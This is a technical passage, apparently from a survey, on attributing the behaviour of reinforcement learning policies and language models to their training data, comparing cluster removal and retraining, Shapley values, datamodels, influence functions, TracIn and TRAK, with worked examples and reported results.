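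Another approach is to reduce the noise itself. Hussing and colleagues make the policy choose more randomly in states where two value networks give different estimates, which keeps small differences in value from reversing the action. Across 18 control tasks, this reduced the difference between runs by up to a factor of 100. However, it changes the training procedure, so the explanation would apply to the more consistent policies it produces, not to a policy already trained without it.

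### How many runs are enough

Suppose 90 per cent of full-data policies choose "right" in some state, and we want to detect a fall to 70 per cent. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level that finds a real fall of this size four times out of five (80 per cent *power*), the usual approximation for the number of runs in each condition is

$$n=\frac{\Bigl(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Bigr)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

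where $p_1=0.9$, $p_2=0.7$ and $\bar p=0.8$ is their average. The result is 62 runs with the cluster and 62 without it. The same formula gives these numbers for other changes:

| Share choosing the action, with and without the cluster | Runs per condition | Runs per condition, corrected for ten clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 30% | 10 | 17 |
| 90% and 70% | 62 | 105 |
| 60% and 50% | 388 | 658 |

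The approximation is rough for the smallest samples. The same runs can be reused for every state, and the full-data policies can be reused for every cluster, but each cluster needs its own set of retrained policies, so the compute needed for extra seeds is a serious constraint.

With only five runs per condition, a standard exact test reaches the 5 per cent level only if the number of policies choosing the action differs by at least four between conditions, for example five out of five compared with one out of five. In other reinforcement learning research, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found that comparing average scores from five runs per task on an Atari benchmark produced false positives more than half of the time.

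Recording only the chosen action discards information. Many policies compute a score for every action, so researchers can record the lead of "right", which is its score minus the highest score among the other actions. The policy chooses "right" whenever this lead is positive. If the lead varies between seeds according to a normal distribution with the same spread in both conditions, a fall from 90 to 70 per cent means the average lead fell by 0.76 standard deviations. Detecting that drop takes about 28 runs per condition, compared with 62 when recording only the chosen action.

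## Overlapping clusters and the cost of retraining

Removing one cluster at a time can miss the influence of overlapping clusters, as in the example of the two Seaquest clusters that both teach surfacing. Overlap may also explain some of the grid cells where no removal by Deshmukh and colleagues changed the action. Testing for overlap requires removing clusters together, and each combination takes another set of training runs.

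### Needed and sufficient

Let $v(S)$ be the share of training runs that produce a policy choosing action $a$ at state $s$ when the data contain only the clusters in $S$. If $N$ is the set of all clusters, the removal effect of cluster $j$ is $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{j\})$. Suppose there are only two clusters, A and B, and policies never choose $a$ at $s$ when both clusters are removed from the training data.

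| | Either cluster is enough | Both clusters are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the action with A alone, or with B alone | 1 | 0 |
| Share choosing the action with both | 1 | 1 |
| Removal effect of each cluster | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each cluster (defined below) | ½ | ½ |

A cluster is *needed* if the action disappears without it, and *sufficient* if the action appears with that cluster alone. If either of two clusters is enough to produce the action, both are sufficient and neither is needed. A removal effect of zero can therefore mean that a cluster is irrelevant or that another can replace it. If both clusters are needed, their removal effects add up to 2 for a single action, so removal effects are not shares of responsibility.

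Real clusters usually overlap only in part. Suppose 95 per cent of policies trained on everything turn left, 85 per cent do so without A, 85 per cent without B, and 20 per cent without both. Each removal effect is 0.10, but removing both clusters has an effect of 0.75. The *interaction* between the two measures the discrepancy:

$$v(N)-v(N\setminus\{A\})-v(N\setminus\{B\})+v(N\setminus\{A,B\}).$$

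The interaction here is −0.55. A negative interaction means the clusters can substitute for each other, and a positive one means they work together. The estimate combines four shares, compared with two for a removal effect, so it has roughly twice the variance with the same number of seeds.

Testing every pair of clusters can still miss overlap among three. If any one of the three "exploration variety" clusters that Rishav and colleagues found in Seaquest were enough for the policy to learn a certain action, the policy would still learn it after any two were removed.

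### Shapley values

The *Shapley value*, from game theory, divides the credit for a joint result among the members of a group. Imagine adding the clusters to the data one at a time in a random order, and retraining after each addition. The Shapley value of cluster $j$ is the average rise in $v$ when $j$ arrives, taken over all possible orders:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

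If either cluster A or cluster B is enough to produce an action, whichever is added first gets all the credit, so each has a Shapley value of one half. This corrects the misleading zeros from removing one cluster at a time. But if both clusters are needed, whichever is added second gets all the credit, and each value is again one half. The Shapley value therefore cannot distinguish the two cases. This matters to a developer who wants to get rid of the action, because deleting A alone works if both clusters are needed but achieves nothing if either is enough.

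The values always add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, where $v(\varnothing)$ is the share for untrained networks, so they divide a total among the clusters, which removal effects do not. But the average is computed from many policies that have little in common with the policy to be explained. With ten clusters, $j$ is among the first five to arrive in half of all orders, and in those orders the policies compared have learned from at most five clusters. A submarine policy trained on two clusters may play so badly that its choice of action is poor evidence of how a competent player would choose.

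### Predicting the result of a removal

A *datamodel* is a regression that predicts the outcome of training from the groups included in the data. Ilyas and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022. One trains models on many subsets, records the outcome for each, and fits a formula. The simplest is linear:

$$\hat v(z)=\theta_0+\sum_j\theta_j z_j,$$

where $z_j$ is 1 if group $j$ is in the data and 0 if it is not.

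A linear datamodel describes overlap poorly because it gives each group a fixed contribution. If either A or B is enough, the fitted model is $0.25+0.5z_A+0.5z_B$. It predicts a share of 1.25 with both clusters and 0.75 without A, but the true share is 1 in both cases. Adding up gradient-based scores for single examples to predict the effect of a joint removal has the same weakness. Including a product term makes the formula exact. It becomes $z_A+z_B-z_Az_B$ if either cluster is enough and $z_Az_B$ if both are needed.

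The number of such terms grows quickly. Ten clusters have 45 pairs, 120 triples and 1,024 terms in all, including the constant. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, keep the interactions but write them more compactly. One of their two main forms is a sum of a few products:

$$\hat v(z)=\sum_{r=1}^{R}\prod_j(\alpha_{rj}+\beta_{rj}z_j).$$

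If any one of ten clusters is enough to teach an action, the exact formula is $1-\prod_j(1-z_j)$. It has 1,023 terms when multiplied out, but product form needs only two products, or 40 numbers. The other form, a *tensor train*, is a chain of small tables, one for each cluster.

### Experiments with eight removable groups

Heidari and colleagues tested these datamodels in three settings, each with eight groups of training data, and retrained on all 256 subsets of the groups. None of the trained models was a policy, but the complete results provide a correct answer to compare the estimates with, which studies of policies lack.

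In the simplest setting, each group contains eleven facts that map eleven items to one another. The model has to apply three relations, A, B and C, in sequence. One group teaches B, one teaches C, two teach A, and four are distractors. In an idealised version, the model succeeds only if it has B, C and at least one of the A groups. Removing B or C then has an effect of 1, while removing either A group alone has no effect. The Shapley values are 5/12 each for B and C and 1/12 for each A group. Relation A is as necessary as B, but the two groups that teach it together receive only a sixth of the credit because either can replace the other. Removing both A groups has an effect of 1, which can't be seen from the single-group removal effects or the Shapley values alone.

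When fitted to 64 of the 256 results, the product-form datamodel estimated the Shapley values and the two-way and three-way interactions with a lower average error than the linear, polynomial and other regressions in the same plot. When fitted to 32 results, it was only about as accurate as they were.

The second setting used small transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained from scratch to follow chains of additions. Two groups of training data covered each required step. With 128 observed subsets, the tensor train had a normalised squared error of 0.041 on the remaining subsets, compared with 0.230 for a polynomial with three-way terms. Always predicting the average would give an error of 1.

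Heidari and colleagues had designed both tasks to contain strong overlap, but their third setting was closer to ordinary practice. They fine-tuned a language model to classify news articles, with groups that differed in features such as document length and the number of wrong labels. They trained on all 256 subsets with each of six model settings and three seeds, which took 4,608 runs. With 128 observed subsets, the typical error in the Shapley values was 33 per cent for the tensor train, 36 per cent for the linear datamodel and 12 per cent for KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values directly. The tensor form is useful when groups interact strongly, but it's uncertain whether behaviour clusters do.

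Single removal failed badly on a larger version of the addition task, which had twelve groups, again with two for each required step. Leaving out any one group did not change the training examples, because each example also came from another group, so every removal effect was exactly zero. When Heidari and colleagues used these scores to choose four groups that together taught all the steps, they succeeded in 10 per cent of cases. A polynomial datamodel with three-way terms succeeded every time.

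### Training an imitator on each behaviour alone

Rishav and colleagues use the opposite test. After dividing the recordings into behaviours, they train one *imitator* on each, a model that learns to copy the recorded actions. To explain an action, they show the same state to every imitator and name the behaviour whose imitator responds most similarly. For continuous actions, they choose the smallest mean squared difference. For discrete actions, they compare the policy's probabilities $p_a$ with those of each imitator, $p_k$, and choose the smallest cross-entropy:

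$$k^*=\arg\min_k\Bigl(-\sum_j p_{a,j}\log p_{k,j}\Bigr).$$

This tests whether a cluster is sufficient to teach an action. If the imitator trained on "filling oxygen" surfaces in the same situation as the policy, those recordings are enough to teach an imitator to surface there. The test is useful when clusters overlap, because if two clusters could each teach the action, both of their imitators would match it. Reporting every close match would reveal the overlap, but the published rule selects only the closest.

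The test cannot show that the policy needed the behaviour or learned the action from it. For example, an imitator trained on recordings of falls into lava steps into the lava, but a policy trained on rewards learns from the same recordings to avoid it. Because their actions differ, the test will credit some other behaviour, even though the policy learned its action from the falls. Removing those recordings and retraining the policy could detect their influence.

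A policy trained on rewards also learns differently from an imitator. It can combine the start of one recorded route with the end of another, and an action that depends on both might not be reproduced by any single imitator. The rule still selects a behaviour, because one imitator is always the closest, however poor the match.

With discrete actions, the rule also favours narrow behaviours. If the policy is certain to go left, the cross-entropy is $-\log p_k(\text{left})$, so the rule selects the imitator that gives "left" the highest probability. The Seaquest behaviours include "moving left", "moving right" and "moving downwards". An imitator trained only on moves to the left may give "left" a probability of 0.99 in almost any situation, while the one for "filling oxygen" gives it 0.7 in the situation being explained. The method would then attribute the submarine's move to "moving left",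 which does little more than restate the action.

Rishav and colleagues report that the attributions were highly accurate, but they give no accuracy figure. For instance, they say that shooting sequences were consistently attributed to the shooting cluster. This agreement shows that the imitators can recognise behaviours. Testing whether each cluster is sufficient for the policy itself would require training policies on each cluster alone with the original algorithm and comparing them with policies trained on random data of the same size.

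Imitators take much less compute to train than removals. Each recording belongs to one behaviour, so all the imitators together train on one copy of the dataset. Ten single removals together train on nine copies, because each recording is in nine of the ten complementary datasets.

### What the retraining costs

The cost of removing data and retraining is

$$\text{number of subsets}\times\text{number of seeds}\times\text{cost of one training run}.$$

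With five seeds to average out training randomness, the numbers are:

| Training data | Subsets | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full data, and each of ten clusters removed singly | 11 | 55 |
| All pairs of the ten clusters removed, in addition | 45 | 225 |
| All subsets of the ten clusters | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Full data, and each of 1,000 trajectories removed singly | 1,001 | 5,005 |

If one run takes four hours on a single processor, the 55 runs take about nine days. Removing every pair of clusters as well brings the total to 47 days, and training on every subset would take more than two years. HalfCheetah has 1,000 trajectories, so removing each one in turn would take almost as long as training on every subset of ten clusters. Five seeds are also too few to detect a fall from 90 to 70 per cent with ten clusters. That requires 105 runs per condition, or 1,155 runs for the single removals alone.

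The retraining is done only once, because the same policies serve for every state, but they cannot be used to explain a policy trained on different data. *TREX* creates a separate dataset for each combination of robot and preference. Its nine combinations therefore required 42 policies, each trained in a single run. Nine were trained on all the pieces, and the other 33 were trained with one cluster removed.

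A search tailored to one state can find a minimal set of clusters with fewer training runs than trying every subset. It starts with all ten clusters removed and puts them back one at a time. If the action returns, the search removes that cluster again; otherwise, the cluster stays in. After ten steps, removing the clusters still missing is enough to eliminate the action, and putting back any one of them restores it. With five seeds, this takes 50 runs, plus a check that untrained networks don't already favour the action. If either A or B is enough to produce the action, the search finds both. If both are needed, it finds only one, depending on the order in which it puts them back. The search also assumes that adding data never makes the action less likely, which is false for recordings of falls into lava. Since each step depends on the previous result, another state may require a new search.

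Published studies give little information about how much computation retraining takes. Deshmukh and colleagues trained their Seaquest policies in parallel on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, and did the same for HalfCheetah, but they do not report how long this took. With one run per dataset, they needed nine policies for Seaquest and eleven for HalfCheetah, so a single processor was enough for the method as published. Using five seeds would take 45 runs for Seaquest and 55 for HalfCheetah. Heidari and colleagues used Quadro RTX 8000 workstation cards for a version of their addition task with 24 groups. This took nearly 4,000 runs, but each run trained a small network for only 1,000 updates.

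### Smaller models

*TREX* uses smaller models to save computation, but the amount it needs still rises in proportion to the number of clusters. The paper describes the analysis as computationally intensive.

A smaller model may also need different clusters from the expert, because whether clusters overlap depends on the learner. A large network might generalise from recordings of surfacing on the left of the screen to surfacing on the right, whereas a small one might need recordings of both. A reasonable compromise is to screen all the clusters with small models, then repeat the most important removals with the full-sized one. This saves most of the compute but can miss a cluster that affects only the larger network.

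### Continuing from a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a partly trained model. Retraining from a checkpoint saved four fifths of the way through training takes a fifth of the compute of a full run. Fifty removals then take as much compute as ten full runs, in addition to the five runs on all the data.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) developed this approach for language models in *Rewriting History*. They choose test questions on which the model shows some behaviour at a certain point in training, and find documents in the preceding batch of data that might have caused it. Then they change those documents, go back to the checkpoint before the batch, and train on the changed batch. Comparing the original and retrained models on the same questions shows what the change did. For example, to find out why a model names Paris as the capital of France, one could replace every document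 in the batch that mentions both Paris and France with one that doesn't. Replacing documents instead of deleting them keeps the amount of data the same.

They applied this to factual knowledge and to gender bias, where they swapped the gender of pronouns in documents mentioning certain professions. They conclude that existing ways of finding the relevant documents do not fully explain what a model knows or how it is biased. Overlap could be one reason, since a model can learn about Paris from a document that the search missed or from an earlier batch that the checkpoint was already trained on.

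Continuing from a checkpoint without some of the data therefore tests what that data contributed after the checkpoint. For a language model trained on documents in a recorded order, this can be close to the original question if the relevant documents all come late. Offline reinforcement learning normally draws each batch at random from the whole dataset. Deshmukh and colleagues used batches of 256 steps for Seaquest, so a cluster with an eighth of the data would supply about 32 steps to every batch, starting with the first. No useful checkpoint comes before the cluster, and a policy that continues without it may keep an action it has already learned. Several continuations from one checkpoint also share a history, so they are evidence about that run and not about the training procedure.

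### Sharded training

*Machine unlearning* is the study of how to remove the influence of part of the training data from a trained model. One technique splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. Removing an example's influence then requires retraining only the model whose shard contained it.

If each behaviour cluster is one shard with its own model, removing a cluster only means ignoring its model's vote, with no retraining. For each seed, training ten models on a tenth of the data each takes about as much compute as one full run, and gives the result for all 1,024 subsets of clusters. But the explanation applies to the committee, which is a different policy from one trained on all the data together, so it is faithful only if the committee is the policy actually in use. If one cluster shows how to reach a door and another shows what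 lies behind it, a single policy trained on both can learn that the door is worth reaching, but neither of the separate models can. Voting also creates overlap between clusters. If six of ten models vote for "right", removing any one still leaves a majority, so no cluster appears to be needed.

### Reusing random subsets

Training on random subsets of the clusters gets more information from each run than removing one cluster at a time. Suppose each of 55 runs includes each cluster with probability one half. Each cluster is then present in about 27 runs and absent from about 27, compared with five of each when clusters are removed one at a time. If a regression accounts for the other clusters, the variance due to seeds in each estimate falls to about a fifth. Each run can use a new seed, and the same runs provide information about pairs of clusters.

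Heidari and colleagues applied this approach to Qwen2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. Ten small groups of documents associated people with sports or with types of music, and each sport had a matching type of music. They fine-tuned the model on 88 of the 1,024 possible subsets and repeated four of these runs with two more seeds. A product-form datamodel explained 67 per cent of the variance in the model's answers for subsets it had not seen, compared with 58 per cent for a linear one. This advantage is modest, since it is about as large as the variation between ways of splitting the data. The product-form datamodel also identified four of the five pairs of groups expected to interact most strongly, and another datamodel with two-way terms did equally well.

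Retraining on more subsets cannot make up for a formula that leaves out the overlap. In the addition task with 24 groups, doubling the number of observed subsets from 512 to 1,024 reduced the linear datamodel's error only from 0.69 to 0.67, while the tensor train's error fell from 0.19 to 0.07.

Training on random halves of the data also measures something different, namely what a cluster contributes when about half of the others are missing. If either A or B is enough on its own, removing A from the full data changes nothing, but A has an average effect of one half in these runs because B is missing from half of them. Including each cluster with 90 per cent probability brings the policies closer to the original. But two given clusters are then both missing in only one run in a hundred, so 55 runs would provide almost no information about whether they overlap.

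## Estimating the effect of removal from gradients

Gradient methods use a single trained model to estimate the effect of removing data, so they can score thousands of trajectories separately without further training. The estimate is exact only for very small changes in the weight of the examples, so it is only approximate for a change as large as removing a behaviour cluster.

### The influence function for one example

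Suppose the trained weights $\hat\theta$ minimise the average loss over $n$ training examples,

$$R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i L(z_i,\theta).$$

Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The best weights move to $\hat\theta_\epsilon$, where the gradient of the new loss is zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

For small $\epsilon$, the two sets of weights are close together. The first term is then approximately $H(\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta)$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$ at $\hat\theta$. Solving for the shift gives

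$$\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta\approx-\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Each example has weight $1/n$ in the average, so removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon=-1/n$. For any quantity $f$ that depends smoothly on the weights, the predicted change is therefore

$$\Delta f\approx\frac1n\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

To explain an action, $f$ can be the action's score minus the score of the next-best action. The chosen action is unsuitable as $f$ because it stays the same under small changes in the weights and then switches abruptly.

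The formula has three factors. The gradient $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ measures how strongly the example pulls on the weights, and it is near zero if the model already fits the example perfectly. The inverse Hessian measures how weakly the rest of the data constrains the weights. In a direction that few other examples constrain, even a small pull moves the weights a long way. The gradient $\nabla f$ determines how much that movement affects the action in question.

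Koh and Liang left out the first two factors to show that they matter, using a simple classifier that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens. When they dropped the part of the gradient that depends on how badly the model fits an example, the formula overestimated the influence of many images. Without the Hessian, every training image of a seven appeared to help the model recognise a given seven, although many of them made this harder.

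Finding $H^{-1}\nabla f$ usually takes the most computation. Iterative methods can do this without writing out $H$, but it must be done once for each action to be explained. Each training example then requires only its own gradient and one dot product. With retraining, the computation goes into training the policy again after each removal, and explaining another action adds almost none.

### Adding up a group

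The estimated effect of removing a group is the sum of the estimates for its members, so a trajectory's score is the sum of its steps' scores, and a cluster's score is the sum of its trajectories' scores. Once the individual scores have been computed, one can try other clusterings without any new training to check whether an explanation depends on the grouping.

The sum is wrong even when every single estimate is almost perfect. Consider an imitation policy with only one state and one torque to predict. With a squared loss, it learns the average $\bar x$ of the $n$ recorded torques. Removing $g$ recordings with average $\bar x_G$ changes this prediction by

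$$\frac{g}{n-g}\,(\bar x-\bar x_G),\qquad\text{while the estimate is}\qquad\frac{g}{n}\,(\bar x-\bar x_G).$$

The estimate is too small, equal to the true change multiplied by $1-g/n$, because $H$ still includes the contribution of the removed recordings. Suppose 100 recordings average 0.5 and we remove 20 that average 0.9. The remaining recordings average 0.40, a change of −0.10, but the estimated change is −0.08. If we removed only one recording, the error would be 1 per cent.

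This error can change the order of the clusters only if their sizes differ. For example, removing a tenth of the data with a gap of 1.0 between the averages changes the prediction by 0.111, and the estimate is 0.100. Removing two fifths with a gap of 0.24 changes it by 0.160, but the estimate is only 0.096. The estimates therefore rank the smaller cluster first, although removing the larger one changes the prediction more.

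The errors can be much larger for behaviour clusters, because a cluster may supply a tenth of the dataset but nearly all the experience in certain states. Suppose the policy learns a separate average for each state, and one state has 20 recordings. The 18 from the cluster have a torque of 1, and the other two have a torque of 0. The policy predicts 0.9. Without the cluster it would predict 0, but the estimate is a fall of only 0.09, to 0.81. The estimated fall is a tenth of the true one because the factor here is $1-18/20$. The example of the twenty similar walks has the same problem.

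A *Newton step* corrects this by using the Hessian of the remaining data:

$$\Delta\theta\approx\frac1n\,H_{-G}^{-1}\sum_{z\in G}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta),\qquad H_{-G}=\frac1n\sum_{z_i\notin G}\nabla^2L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

It is exact for linear models with squared loss, including both torque examples. However, each group needs its own Hessian, which would be impractical for thousands of candidate groups but not for ten clusters.

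Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how much these errors matter on real data. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups, each with 0.25 to 25 per cent of the examples, and retrained without each group. Some groups were drawn from clusters of similar examples. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects ranged from 0.89 to 0.99, although the estimates were usually too small. The Newton step estimated the size of the effects much more accurately.

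Koh and colleagues also tested groups with a known source. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by paid workers, the most prolific worker had contributed 35,000 examples. The influence function predicted that the model would do worse without them, and retraining confirmed this. The results are encouraging for ranking groups, but all the models were logistic regressions or their multi-class equivalent. Koh and colleagues also constructed artificial datasets in which the ranking fails, and one in which the influence estimate and the Newton step have opposite signs. They left open whether the good rankings would carry over to neural networks.

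### TracIn

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, follows the training run instead of starting from its end. When training takes a step of size $\eta$ on example $z$, the weights change by $-\eta\nabla L(z,\theta)$. The loss on some other example $q$ then changes by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla L(q,\theta)^{\top}\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning from $z$ also reduces the loss on $q$. TracIn adds up these reductions over training. Recording every step would be expensive, so in practice it uses a few saved checkpoints:

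$$\text{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_t\eta_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_t)^{\top}\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

For a policy, $q$ can be the state and action to be explained, and its loss can be the negative log-probability of that action. A high score then means that training on $z$ made the action more likely.

TracIn requires no Hessian and doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. However, it adds up an example's contributions at each step without accounting for later steps that undo them, so its score can differ from the effect of removing the example. In the average torque example, the prediction soon settles, but each recording keeps pulling it towards that recording's value, and the pulls cancel. TracIn still adds each recording's pull to that recording's score, so doubling the length of training would nearly double the scores without changing the effect of removing a recording.

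### TRAK

TRAK, introduced by Park and colleagues in 2023, replaces the network with a much simpler model for which the influence formula works well. It has four steps:

1. Choose the output to explain. For a classifier, this is the log-odds of the correct answer, and for a policy with discrete actions it could be the log-odds of the recorded action. Near the trained weights, approximate this output by a linear function of the weights. The network then becomes a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients of the output.
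2. Multiply each gradient by the same random matrix, which shortens it from millions of numbers to a few thousand. Such a projection roughly preserves the dot products between gradients.
3. Apply the influence formula to this small regression.
4. Repeat with several trained networks and average the results, which reduces the effect of the random seed.

For one network, the score of training example $i$ for query $q$ is

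$$\tau_i(q)=\phi(q)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_i)\,(1-p_i),$$

where $\phi$ is a projected gradient, $\Phi$ contains the projected gradients of all training examples, and $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer for example $i$. The matrix $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ plays the role of the Hessian, and $1-p_i$ reduces the score of examples that the network already fits.

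Storing the projected gradients still takes a lot of space. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) stores each gradient as a product of two thin matrices, which takes up to 20 times less space than an earlier method, LoGRA. The paper applies the method to a language model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million training examples. With ten fixed behaviour clusters, storage is hardly a concern, because the group estimate needs only the sum of the gradients in each cluster. The individual gradients are needed when the groups are not known in advance.

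### What deep networks and learned values add

The derivation assumes that training ends at the only minimum of the loss. But a deep network has many sets of weights that fit the data about equally well, and training often stops before reaching any minimum. The Hessian may then have no usable inverse. The usual remedy is to replace it with a matrix built from gradients, such as $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$, and add a positive constant to the diagonal, which is called *damping*. More damping makes the result more stable but reduces the effect of the curvature, and with very heavy damping only a dot product of gradients remains.

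Even a perfect calculation would describe what happens near the trained weights, whereas retraining restarts from random ones and may end up somewhere else. Early tests did not always compare the estimates with retraining from scratch. Koh and Liang reported a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual changes for a small image network with 2,616 weights, but they measured the actual changes by removing an example and continuing training from the existing weights for 30,000 steps. Basu, Pope and Feizi later found that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones, and that their accuracy depended on the regularisation used in training.

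Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement with retraining into five sources of error. They found that the estimates often closely match a different quantity, the *proximal Bregman response function*, which describes how the trained network would change if it gave less weight to one example while keeping its other outputs and its weights close to their present values. Because this quantity describes one network rather than the training procedure, a gradient estimate that disagrees with retraining can still be informative about a deployed network.

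The effect of removal is also harder to estimate for policies trained with learned values. Imitation learning uses the recorded actions as fixed targets, but soft actor-critic fits $Q(s,a)$ to a target that includes the network's own estimate of the next state's value. An influence function that treats this target as fixed leaves out how removing data changes it.

Suppose a grid policy stores a separate value for every cell and action, and one recorded walk starts in the cell to the right of (1,1) and reaches a goal without visiting (1,1). Training on this walk raises the value of that neighbouring cell, which raises the target for moving right in (1,1). If the targets are held fixed, the walk's influence on the move in (1,1) is exactly zero, because the gradients for the walk and the move involve different stored values. TracIn also gives zero for the same reason. Both methods would therefore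 miss the kind of distant walk that makes the example of Deshmukh and colleagues interesting.

The influence function can be corrected by starting from the condition that the average training update is zero and replacing $H$ with the derivative of that update, including the part that passes through the targets. The corrected formula gives the distant walk its share of the influence. Even without this correction, the scores in a neural network would rarely be exactly zero, because all states share weights. But a score that comes from shared weights reflects how the network generalises, not how value travels from the goal back to the cell. All these estimates also treat the dataset as fixed, so they would miss any change in the data a policy collects for itself.

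### Testing the estimates by retraining

Researchers usually compare gradient methods with retraining by means of the *linear datamodeling score*. They draw $M$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ of the training data, retrain on each, and record the output $y_m$ for a query $q$. The predicted output for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the two,

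$$\text{LDS}(q)=\rho\Bigl(\{y_m\}_{m=1}^{M},\;\Bigl\{\sum_{i\in S_m}\tau_i(q)\Bigr\}_{m=1}^{M}\Bigr),$$

averaged over queries. It is 1 if the method puts all the subsets in the right order and about 0 if it does no better than chance.

Li and colleagues computed it for GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, using 100 random halves of the data, with five training runs on each. The table gives the results for the settings with the most storage.

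| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the network's internal representations | 0.010 | 0.15 seconds |
| Gradient products without curvature | 0.058 | 3.5 minutes |
| LoGRA: projected gradients with curvature | 0.312 | 3.5 minutes |
| LoRIF: compressed gradients with curvature | 0.343 | 4.8 minutes |
| EK-FAC: full gradients with curvature | 0.394 | 20 hours |

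Similarity is almost unrelated to the result of retraining here. This is a reason not to explain an action by the recordings that look most like the current situation, at least if the explanation is meant to identify what the model learned from. The large gap between the second and third rows suggests that the resistance of the other data matters as much in this network as in Koh and Liang's small classifier.

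The score is less suited to judging estimates for behaviour clusters. Since it uses only ranks, a method whose estimates are all ten times too small could still score 1. The score also relies on random halves of the data, which rarely leave out a whole behaviour. If the policy learned a move from twenty similar walks, a random half would omit all twenty about once in a million draws. A method could therefore score well and still fail completely at estimating the effect of removing all twenty, which is the removal that would change the action.

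Li and colleagues also tested single removals directly. They took 1,024 text sequences, picked 50 at random, and trained one model on the full set and one without each of the 50. They repeated this with 50 seeds, for 2,550 runs in total. Within each seed, all runs shared their initial weights and batches, and the removed sequence left a gap in its batch. They averaged the measured effects and the estimates over the seeds.

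For LoRIF, the rank correlation across the 50 removals averaged 0.397 over 487 queries, compared with 0.365 for LoGRA. If the estimates and effects were jointly normal, a correlation of 0.397 would mean that the estimates put two removals in the right order about 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. The agreement is real but weak, and it comes from a favourable set-up with short training runs, paired seeds and one example removed at a time. Some of the disagreement may come from noise that remains after averaging over 50 seeds. Comparing the average effects from two halves of the seeds would give a limit on how well any method could do.

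The group test gave clearer results. Using 232,585 text sequences, Li and colleagues picked ten queries and removed the sequences with the highest or the lowest scores for each. They measured the change in *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. These are the changes for LoRIF, averaged over three seeds:

| Sequences removed | Highest scores removed | Lowest scores removed |
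|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 1% | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 10% | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 25% | +13.11 | −4.25 |

Removing data also shortened training, because the number of passes stayed the same. But the two columns have the same amount of data and the same length of training. With a quarter of the data removed, the difference of 17.4 between them must therefore come from which sequences were removed or from chance differences between runs. This suggests that the scores correctly predict the direction of the effect even for very large groups.

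However, these groups were easier to judge than behaviour clusters. Every sequence in them had an extreme score, so errors in individual scores could hardly change the sign of the total. A behaviour cluster usually mixes trajectories that support an action with trajectories that oppose it, so its estimated effect is the difference between two sums, and modest errors in either sum could reverse its sign.

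### Robot demonstrations

*CUPID* applies influence functions to robot policies that imitate human demonstrations, to estimate which demonstrations helped the robot succeed. No single recorded action is enough to determine this. Success depends on the robot's surroundings as well as its network, so the gradient of success cannot be computed directly. *CUPID* instead uses a standard result from reinforcement learning that expresses the gradient of the expected return in terms of the log-probabilities of the actions the robot took.

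The robot first attempts the task several times. For every action in an attempt $\tau$ and every step in a demonstration $\xi$, the method computes the influence $\Psi_a$ of that step on the log-probability of the action. It adds these up and weights each attempt by its return $R(\tau)$, which is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure:

$$\Psi(\xi)=\mathbb E_{\tau}\Bigl[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\bigl((s',a'),(s,a)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

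Here $T$ is the number of steps in a trajectory. A demonstration gets a high score if it made the actions in successful attempts more likely or those in failed attempts less likely. Agia, whose thesis includes this work, says the individual influences come from TRAK. The experiments used at most 100 attempts in simulation and 25 on a real robot.

In one experiment, a robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like structure. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and the rest picked it up and moved it first. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed in the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. The sliding demonstrations had made those failed actions more likely, so these demonstrations got low scores, even though the robot had never succeeded by any other means. Policies retrained on the data chosen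 by *CUPID* succeeded in 84 to 88 per cent of attempts.

Another task was to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether a second book lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls were more common against a white background. The policy had partly learned to choose by the background, so it often pulled horizontally when it should not have, and it succeeded in 11 of 25 attempts (44 per cent). The scores identified the horizontal pulls with a white background, and retraining on the chosen data raised the success rate to 21 of 25 (84 per cent).

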